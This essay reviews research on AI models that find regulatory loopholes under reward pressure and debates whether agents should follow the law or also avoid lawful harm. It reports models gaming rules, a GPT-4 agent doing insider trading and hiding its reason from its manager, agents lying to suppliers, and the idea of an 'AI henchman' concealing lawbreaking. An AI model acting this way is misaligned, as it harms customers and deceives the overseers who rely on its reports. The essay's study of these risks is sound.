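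Training mattered far more in some simulations. In one, a social-media scheme that paid authors for engagement, repeated prompting never scored above 720, while the trained model scored about 25 times as much. The trained model found that one measure of engagement was enough to reach the limit for each article, and that a rule on rolling submissions let it raise the total.

About 9% of the trained model's strategies matched no known fix, compared with 16% for plain sampling and 21% for each of the other methods. Some of these unmatched strategies may be useless, and others may be loopholes that regulators have never noticed. Checking them against the answer key cannot show which are which, because the key contains only known weaknesses.

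Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four smaller open models from Alibaba and Google, and these models matched 46–52% of the historical fixes. The main model matched slightly more with plain sampling. This is good evidence that other models also find loopholes, but not that training made them better at it.

### Trading plans for company insiders

One of the historical regulations is SEC Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000. An executive who is paid partly in shares may need to sell some to buy a house, but she often knows things about the company that investors do not. The rule gives her a defence against an insider trading charge if she set up a trading plan in good faith before she learned the inside information. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) recounts concerns that insiders adopted plans shortly before important announcements and cancelled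 plans opportunistically.

Suppose an executive's trading plan sells 1,000 shares a month at about $50. She learns that a drug trial has succeeded and cancels the next sale. After the announcement the shares rise to $60, so she is $10,000 better off than if she had kept to the plan. She used inside information but did not trade, so a fraud claim would lack a required element, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.

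The Rule 10b5-1 defence has never covered an executive who already knows of bad news when she adopts a trading plan, as prosecutors argued in *United States v. Peizer*. The difficulty is proving what she knew on the day she adopted it.

In 2022 the SEC amended the rule to require a waiting period before the first trade, more disclosure and new certifications, and to restrict overlapping plans. With those fixes removed, the trained model matched 40% of the answer key, compared with 80% for a set of international tax rules and 90% for bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues do not describe the trading plans the model proposed because they withhold detailed strategies that could be used to exploit rules still in force.

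### Cheap flights and delayed medicines

The paper prints one of the model's strategies in full, for airline tickets. It relies partly on hidden-city ticketing. If a flight from New York to Chicago costs $300, but a flight to Denver with a change in Chicago costs $200, a traveller bound for Chicago can buy the Denver ticket and get off in Chicago. The strategy also includes several other tactics, such as carrying only hand luggage, since the airline would send a checked suitcase on to Denver. It matched nine of the ten fixes in the answer key.

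The plan also advised travellers not to link frequent-flyer accounts to unusual bookings. In the simulation, an airline may confiscate miles from customers who break its contract terms. This advice on avoiding notice suggests that the plan broke some of those terms, so part of its success came from weak enforcement rather than a gap in the rules.

This loophole also probably does little harm. The airline loses $100 on a fare it set itself, though other passengers might eventually pay more. A loophole in drug-patent law does more damage, because patients and insurers pay brand-name prices for longer. Under American law, a drug company that sues over its patents can delay approval of a cheaper generic version for 30 months. Companies used to get several of these delays in a row for the same drug, until Congress limited them to one in 2003.

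After an exploit in the patent simulation, the first rule added closed that same loophole. Later rules limited payments to generic companies for staying off the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Still later rules restricted tactics that Congress has considered banning but has not, such as moving patients to a slightly changed version of a drug.

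Liu and colleagues present this as a case where the search followed the real history of reform and then continued past it. They describe the order as a tendency rather than a guarantee. The match with history is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini wrote the added rules and has probably read about the same reforms.

### Why the model seldom refused

When the researchers asked the untrained model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. It almost never refused when the instructions asked for a high score, even though it then proposed similar strategies. Sampling the model without training it produced as few refusals as training did, so the wording of the request made the difference. The model also refused direct requests more often in the synthetic regulations than in the fictional ones, although both contain the same loopholes.

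The word "hack" makes this a rather extreme comparison, and models might have refused a politer request less often. Refusing would often be wrong anyway. A traveller who wants the cheapest route to Chicago and a small business that wants to pay less tax are both asking for ordinary advice. To tell these requests from harmful ones, a model would have to consider who loses and how much.

Asking the model to review its own strategies did not help much either, as it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found through training. It reliably flagged plans with obvious legal or ethical problems, but tended to miss loopholes that came from vague procedures or from how several rules interacted.

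### Why new rules did not end the search

To see whether the contest would settle down, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical regulations.

| Regulation | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Valid plans in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 (start) | 17% |
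| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

They conclude that repeated patching does not eventually close all the loopholes. Many of the added rules targeted visible features of a successful plan without fixing the weakness it exploited. The model then wrote plans that complied with the new wording but worked in much the same way. For example, a rule might forbid executives from adopting a trading plan in the two weeks before an earnings report. An executive who already knows the results could adopt one 15 days before. A long waiting period between adoption and the first trade works better, because her information will probably be public by the time she sells.

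The figures are less discouraging than the conclusion. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five simulations, so the later loopholes were worth less. In four simulations, no plan in the last round was valid. The added rules may have closed every loophole the model could find, or a list of up to 58 rules may have become too restrictive for any plan to satisfy. Rules that restrictive would be bad for a real regulator because they would also block honest conduct.

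Heavier penalties did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole but still found most of the historical ones, probably because a plan designed to stay within the rules seldom incurs the penalty. Changes to the training method also had modest effects. On the insider-trading, tax and bankruptcy rules, the best change reduced the average share of fixes matched from 70% to 57%.

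Outside the simulation, closing a loophole seems to have worked at least once. In *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) studied how executives traded after the SEC changed the rule. According to Honigsberg and Jackson's summary, far fewer trades took place soon after executives adopted a trading plan, and sales under these plans became less predictive of a fall in the share price. Both changes suggest that executives were using inside information less.

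Honigsberg and Jackson doubt that the amended rule alone caused all of this. Companies were strengthening their own policies in the same years, partly because the SEC had brought several prominent cases. Many companies make executives ask the legal department before adopting or cancelling a plan, and ban trading in certain weeks of each quarter whether or not anyone has inside information. Liu and colleagues' simulations don't include a company lawyer who can reject a plan because it looks suspicious.

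Real regulators are also much slower than Gemini. Institutional investors petitioned the SEC for waiting periods in 2012, and the agency adopted them ten years later. An agent that found a new loophole every few months would have plenty of time to profit from each one.

### Memory, the simulator and the reward

The model does not need to recognise a regulation to find its weaknesses. Plain sampling matched 60.60% of the loopholes planted in the fictional regulations, which are the best check on whether the model was remembering famous loopholes from its training text, such as hidden-city ticketing, which has had years of press coverage.

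Memory may still explain part of the gain from training. The trained model did better than plain sampling on real regulations but worse in the imaginary worlds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way each invented regulation concentrates its weaknesses around a planted loophole, which leaves little else to find. But the synthetic and fictional regulations contain the same loopholes, and training raised the result by 7.8 points in one set and lowered it by 8.5 in the other. If a change of names or chance can produce differences that large, the 7.5-point gain on the historical regulations is not firm evidence that training helps.

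In another test, a model trained only on historical regulations matched over 15 points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the synthetic or fictional sets. This suggests that training had taught it something general. However, the result is inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

The study also depends heavily on Gemini, which simulated the consequences, wrote the new rules and judged the matches. In an earlier version of the paper, people with legal backgrounds checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with one another on 83. Among those 83, they rejected 12 of the 36 matches Gemini had accepted and accepted 6 of the 47 it had rejected. Gemini had counted a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as an attempt to exploit them. The current version reports much better agreement between Gemini and human reviewers, with a kappa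 of 0.86, up from 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the earlier check was more accurate, 61.25% is probably too high, since a single false match is enough for a fix to count as found.

The reward design matters most for interpreting the results. The researchers chose regulations with known loopholes, gave extra reward to any plan that beat the previous best, and banned each successful trick, so a model had to look for new loopholes to keep scoring well. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find them under such pressure, but it does not measure how often one would do so in an ordinary job where honest work is also rewarded.

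### Testing draft rules with the same method

Liu and colleagues propose that regulators run the search for loopholes themselves before a rule takes effect. Suppose a legislature is drafting a ban on advertising based on health records. A model might well suggest using shopping records instead, and the drafters could decide whether to cover those too. The researchers stress that the results are hypotheses for legal experts to check.

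This seems well worth doing and need not be expensive. Plain sampling found more than half of the historical loopholes, so a ministry could start by asking a model for 60 high-scoring plans and having a lawyer read them. It could then add training for the most important rules.

A draft rule may still have loopholes even if the model finds none. The trained model missed 60% of the fixes to the insider-trading rule, which academics had been writing about for years. The full method also requires someone to list the actions people might take and what each would lead to. A plan gets points only for actions on that list, so the search is better at finding unexpected combinations of known tactics than practices nobody has imagined. It might never have found the supermarket's scheme of mistimed discounts unless its designers had included the timing of offers.

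### From the experiment to deployed assistants

The results do not show that the assistants people use today search for loopholes on their own. The researchers trained fairly small models on artificial tasks, and the models only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. No airline, court or competitor responded to them. Earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite found that language models can identify loopholes, including in tax law, when researchers prompt them carefully. The new study shows that a request for a good score can be enough.

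In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further and predicted an "institutional DDoS", in which automated systems exploit so many policy processes that institutions struggle to cope. The name comes from attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. The prediction is plausible for procedures that cost almost nothing to use, such as online claims and appeals, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how many attempts an institution could handle or how much money it might lose.

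The risk is clearest where a company uses business results to train its agent further. A supermarket might reward its discount agent for profit and have another program reject any illegal offer. This resembles the reward in the experiment, because a legal check determines which offers are eligible and profit determines their rank. The company would never have to ask for a loophole, and the legal check would approve the mistimed discounts. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes as well as filtering requests, so the supermarket would also check whether its regular customers had started to pay more for coffee.

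## The proposal to make AI agents follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. This differs from a supermarket screening its discount agent's offers for legality, which applies the law from outside the agent. A law-following agent would be loyal to its principal (the person or firm it works for) only within the law. It would not have joined the vending machine cartels, but it might well have timed the supermarket's discounts to miss each customer's shopping day.

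### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its principal. A henchman can still look law-abiding. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because the time saved by speeding is not worth the risk of being stopped with drugs in the car. Similarly, a henchman handling a shop's refunds would pay the customers who seemed likely to sue and ignore the rest.

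The distinction comes from legal philosophy. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart later described an "internal point of view", from which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. Whether software can accept anything in this sense is disputed, but developers can try to build agents that behave as if they do, and nobody has to deploy an agent that behaves like Holmes's bad man.

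O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for AI henchmen, agents that would break the law for their users. They expect this demand to come from criminals and also from ordinary people who would not mind if an agent committed minor legal violations for them.

### Which laws an agent would obey

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open exactly which laws an AI agent should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They think requiring agents to obey every law might be too burdensome, and that it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, because it is often unclear what the law requires and because some disobedience helps the law develop.

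This list covers fraud and theft but does not mention most of consumer or securities law. A shop's agent might therefore meet a minimal version of the standard and still pre-tick a box for extra insurance. O'Keefe and colleagues also think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when private firms should have to use law-following agents.

An agent also needs a way to decide what the law means. It could predict how a court would rule if no one bribed the judge or hid the evidence. This works well for questions that courts often decide. It works less well for a new sales method, because the agent would have to predict the first ruling on it.

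### Offences that require a guilty mind

The law currently imposes duties on people and organisations, not on software, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot break it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have acted illegally. O'Keefe prefers to impose real duties on agents, without necessarily giving them rights, because the comparison with a human has limits. Future agents may copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories, and a jury would find it hard to imagine a person doing the same. The comparison also fails for any new law that applies only to AI.

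Many offences require intent, which an agent may lack. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that looking at the act may often be enough. For example, an agent would comply with a law against deceptive business practices if it never made a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property, whatever its state of mind. A legislature could even write a separate criminal code for agents, with no intent requirements.

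Building AI agents to follow the law would close part of the gap left when a legal element such as intent is missing. A trading agent built this way would not place orders it was going to cancel, even if a court could not find that anyone intended to mislead the market. The agent would have to be able to read and apply the rule, which the simple learning program that discovered spoofing could not do.

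But the approach does nothing about tacit collusion, because the missing element there is the agreement, which is itself the forbidden act.

### Why the owner's liability may not be enough

A simpler policy would be to make owners pay for the harm their agents cause and let them choose their agents accordingly. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability but doubt that it is enough. It may be hard to detect a capable agent's illegal conduct or to prove that the agent caused the harm. Some companies have too little money to pay damages. An AI henchman might also hide its lawbreaking from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about it.

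The less often violations are detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter them. Suppose a sales agent gains $5 from each lie and regulators catch one lie in 10,000. The penalty would have to exceed $50,000 for each lie caught to make lying unprofitable, and few courts would impose that for a $5 loss. A law-following agent would not tell the lie even if there were no penalty.

The most persuasive example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system in the warden's job did the same, there might be nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state itself is immune. Businesses have no such immunity, and consumer law already holds them responsible for their agents, so this part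 of the argument doesn't apply to them.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about how well liability would work for private companies. Some expected rules adapted from employers' liability to give firms adequate incentives. Others pointed out that most firms would be insured, so liability would change their conduct only if insurers could price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have improved security much.

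Most of the measures O'Keefe and colleagues propose would take effect before any harm occurs. A government department might have to show that an agent passes a test of law-following before deploying it. They consider lighter duties for private developers, such as disclosing which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it does so. Courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had induced them to sign. Agents could also carry an ID that records their test results, and refuse to deal with agents that lack one.

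If the proposal worked, the state would need fewer investigators and have less reason to intrude on people's privacy. Both benefits depend on the agents being reliable, which nobody has yet shown.

### A lower bound

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places the proposal in a wider field called legal alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend or as some set of values requires. Legal alignment draws on law in three ways: agents can obey legal rules, agents can use judges' methods to interpret unclear instructions, and developers can borrow legal structures, such as the duties an employee owes an employer.

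Kolt and colleagues ask whether the law is too lenient or too strict a target. They consider it lenient because it does not address many important moral questions and contains only a small part of a community's values. They therefore call legal alignment a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, "necessary, but not sufficient". O'Keefe and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming that alignment to law will always be satisfactory, and note that many immoral actions are legal, often rightly. The workshop report calls the law "certainly not a complete guide to moral behavior".

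O'Keefe worked on all three publications, so they are not independent opinions. Still, they show that the proposal's supporters already accept that lawful conduct can be harmful, which a critic might raise as an objection.

The law can also be too strict. People tolerate speeding to a hospital in an emergency, and legislators usually write laws expecting imperfect enforcement. An agent that never broke a law could therefore cause harm that legislators did not want. Kolt and colleagues add that a well-aligned system must refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are right, but this means that even the lower bound depends on some moral judgment from outside the law, or at least outside national law. They suggest international human rights as one source.

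### Four agents sell a phone charger

Suppose an online shop sells two phone chargers that work equally well. One costs $10. The other costs $12, and its maker pays the shop $1.50 for each one sold. The shop's chatbot labels the $12 charger as sponsored and says only true things about both, but it writes warmly about the sponsored one and flatly about the other.

If buyers respond roughly as they did to labelled persuasion in the bookshop experiment, the sponsored charger's share of sales rises from 20% to 55%. With a million buyers a year, 350,000 of them each pay $2 more than they needed to, $700,000 in total, and the shop gains $525,000.

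An agent that obeys the letter of the law checks only that the label is present and that each sentence is true before it makes the sale. Its owner knows what it will and won't do. But it treats any harm the text of the law leaves out as permitted, and under pressure to sell it will look for such harms. In the loophole experiments, a request for a high score could be enough to start such a search.

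The second agent follows the law's purpose. Laws on labelling and deception exist so people can make informed choices, and this agent therefore tells the buyer that the $10 charger works just as well. Kolt and colleagues favour teaching agents to respect a law's spirit as well as its letter, and point out that lawyers' professional rules already forbid frivolous and abusive claims.

But laws often have several purposes, and the final text may be a compromise between them. The US unfairness test protects consumers, but Congress narrowed it in 1994. An agent that enforced the broad aim of consumer protection would undo that compromise. The same problem arises with petrol prices. Competition law arguably aims to keep prices competitive, yet courts have held that firms may lawfully respond to one another's prices. Where the legislature has never considered a subject, there may be no purpose for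 an agent to follow.

The third agent weighs harm to others, so it compares the buyer's loss of $2 with the shop's gain of $1.50 and recommends the cheaper charger. If its developer had told it to give a stranger's loss half the weight of its owner's gain, it would have compared $1 with $1.50 and recommended the sponsored one. If it also counted the two manufacturers, and both chargers cost the same to make, the gains and losses would cancel out, because the $2 has only changed hands. Its behaviour therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose. It could also go wrong by protecting people who should lose, such as a baker whose new competitor sells better bread for less.

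The fourth agent asks a person what to do when the law doesn't address a question. It tells the shop's manager that it could sell more sponsored chargers by describing the other charger without enthusiasm, and asks whether it should. The manager, whose bonus depends on sales, says yes. The agent has followed its instructions, and the buyers still lose $700,000.

Agency law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification, but this is to serve the principal's wishes, not to protect customers. Asking would work better if the question went to a compliance officer with no stake in sales, or if the agent had to keep a record that a regulator could read. The agent also has to recognise that there is something to ask about. An agent that classifies labelled persuasion as lawful, which it probably is in the United States, may never ask. And if the agent asked about every doubtful sentence in a million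 conversations, the manager would soon approve everything without reading it.

### The argument for stopping at the law

The main argument for going no further than the law is legitimacy. In a democracy, voters choose lawmakers, courts review the laws, and there is an accepted procedure for settling disagreements about what the laws mean. There is no comparable procedure for settling moral disagreements. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the controversy over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when an effort to diversify its pictures led it to depict German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many people concluded that a few companies were building their employees' politics into a product that everyone would use.

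The same worry applies to commerce. If thousands of shops use the same model, its developer's view of fair selling becomes the rule for all of them, though no legislature voted for it. A developer might decide that sponsored recommendations are wrong, or that nobody should sell cigarettes or fur.

Supporters of harm-avoidance can answer that no legislature voted for the charger scheme either. That answer is fair when lawmakers have never considered a practice, but weaker when they have considered it and decided not to restrict it. For example, the European Commission examined a broad ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities and chose not to propose it. An agent that imposed the ban anyway would overrule a political decision.

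Developers' values still influence an agent that is required only to follow the law. Someone must decide which laws the agent obeys, how strictly, and whether it interprets them by their wording or their purpose. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that law-following requires explicit design decisions about interpretation and values, which agents would then apply on a huge scale. The developer has less discretion than under a general instruction to do good, but still has considerable discretion.

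A second argument for making agents follow the law is predictability. A firm that delegates its sales needs to know what its agent will do, and statutes and decided cases are far more detailed than a principle such as fairness. A rule against pre-ticked boxes is predictable. The standards that matter most for new practices, such as unfairness and professional diligence, are much less so, and even specialists dispute how they apply to a new sales method. A developer could write a more predictable rule against harm, for example that an agent must mention a cheaper product if it is equally suitable.

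Constraints on an agent can also lose business for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every constraint built into an agent as a tax on its principal's goals. In the example, a shop whose agent recommends the $10 charger gives up $525,000 a year, and a rival with a less scrupulous agent can spend that money on advertising. If customers then move to the rival, the scrupulous shop protects few of them.

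Kolt and colleagues reply that legal alignment may be a subsidy instead of a tax, because a firm whose agent obeys the law faces fewer lawsuits. That is a good argument for following the law, but it doesn't extend to avoiding lawful harm, because nobody can sue over it. A shop that avoids such harm benefits only if customers notice and reward it, which is unlikely when the harm is a $2 loss that each customer doesn't know about. This seems to me the hardest practical objection to leaving harm-avoidance to individual firms, and a reason for marketplaces or legislatures to set a common standard.

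### The argument for adding harm-avoidance

Lawmaking is slow. The EU may need about seven years to overhaul its consumer law, and an agent could try many sales methods in that time. Defenders of law-following answer that general standards such as unfairness apply to a new practice from its first day. Kolt and colleagues add that an agent aligned to the law gets a new target automatically whenever the law changes. That would speed up compliance with a new law, but the legislature would still take just as long to pass it.

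Kolt and colleagues warn that conduct that is harmless from people may be harmful from agents that are far faster or more numerous. At 30 customers a day for 220 days a year, a shop assistant serves 6,600 customers, so the charger shop would need about 150 assistants to do its chatbot's work. But scale also makes mistakes easier to correct, since the shop can change one chatbot overnight, while retraining 150 people would take weeks.

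Those 150 people would also have behaved differently from one another. Some would have quietly told customers that the cheaper charger was fine, others would have grown tired of the pitch, and one might have complained to a newspaper. No statute requires such behavior, but it has limited how far a firm could push a lawful but shabby practice. Similarly, the workshop report argues that AI agents in government that merely do as their principals intend would lack a human official's fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality.

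Salespeople on commission have steered customers for generations, so conscience never made up for gaps in the law very well. Firms still have reputations to protect, and the people who build and manage an agent still have consciences. But those people see a sales report and not the customer, and it is easier to approve a 35-point rise in sponsored sales than to mislead someone face to face.

The case for adding a narrow harm rule to law-following is stronger than the case for adding a general duty to do good. For example, the rule could require an agent to refuse any sales method that works only because the customer does not notice it. The shop could still recommend the sponsored charger and give its reasons, but it could not rely on a deliberately dull description of the other one. The rule would also stop the mistimed discounts. If developers published it, firms would know what to expect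 and legislatures could overrule it. It would not help drivers who pay too much for petrol, because they can already see the price and have nowhere cheaper to go.

A legal duty of loyalty to users might achieve more. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants in the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties. Some imagined agents that would have to balance duties to a broad set of people, perhaps including the general public. Such duties would give harm avoidance the legitimacy of law, but they would also put the charger shop's agent in a permanent conflict of interest, because the shop and the buyer want different things.

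### What developers' own rules ask for

Developers already publish rules for their models that go beyond the law. Kolt and colleagues recount that Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service.

The constitution that replaced it in January 2026 addresses lawful harm directly. It describes "human conscience, professional culture, and basic decency" as a backstop for cases where the letter of the law would permit terrible conduct, and says Claude's work should have the same backstop. It also says Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings", and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses may limit what Claude does for their customers, but may not turn Claude against them.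 On a fair reading, these rules forbid the charger pitch if it is meant to make the buyer believe that the cheaper charger is worse. It is less clear whether they forbid a pitch that is merely one-sided.

OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Under the February 2025 version, models should not, by default, mislead users, even by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. But a developer building a product on the model could override that default with explicit instructions. That version also directed models to consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to pursue that aim directly unless someone instructed them to.

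Anthropic gave its model more room to act on its own judgment than OpenAI did, which offers customers more protection but exposes the company more to the charge of imposing private morals. OpenAI left more to the businesses that use its models, whose interests often conflict with their customers'. Kolt and colleagues object that both companies make these choices with little public input. They also note that such documents give little guidance on applying a principle like fairness, whereas a court can draw on thousands of decided cases.

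### Whether training instils the rules

Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents will not obey the law by default, even if their developers try to make them do so, because current training methods often fail in leading models.

Lack of legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to making AI agents follow the law. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that knows the law may not obey it. Kolt and colleagues find that most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether agents comply with the law while doing other work.

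The vending machine tests are among the few that come close. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which rejected every chance to collude, lied to suppliers and refused refunds in those tests.

Compliance can also weaken when obeying the rules costs money, as it did when the agents in the Harvard experiments had to pay for the time they spent on refund requests. Kolt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 traded shares for a fictional firm that was doing badly. Although GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of insider trading, it usually traded on a tip about a coming merger and then hid the real reason from its manager. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. GPT-4 is now an old model and the firm was imaginary, but most sales agents will face ordinary pressure of this kind because they will work under a revenue target.

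There is less evidence about lawful harm. Claude Opus 4.5 steered buyers in the bookshop experiments, but the researchers had instructed it to, and Anthropic had released it shortly before publishing the current constitution.

Kolt and colleagues recommend testing agents before and after deployment, with independent researchers trying to provoke failures that a standard benchmark would miss. Relying on a benchmark alone is risky because training a model to score well on it may teach the model to break the law in ways that are harder to detect. A reasonable test of lawful harm would be to have the same agent run the charger shop twice, once with comfortable profits and once when the shop is about to close, and compare how it describes the $10 charger.
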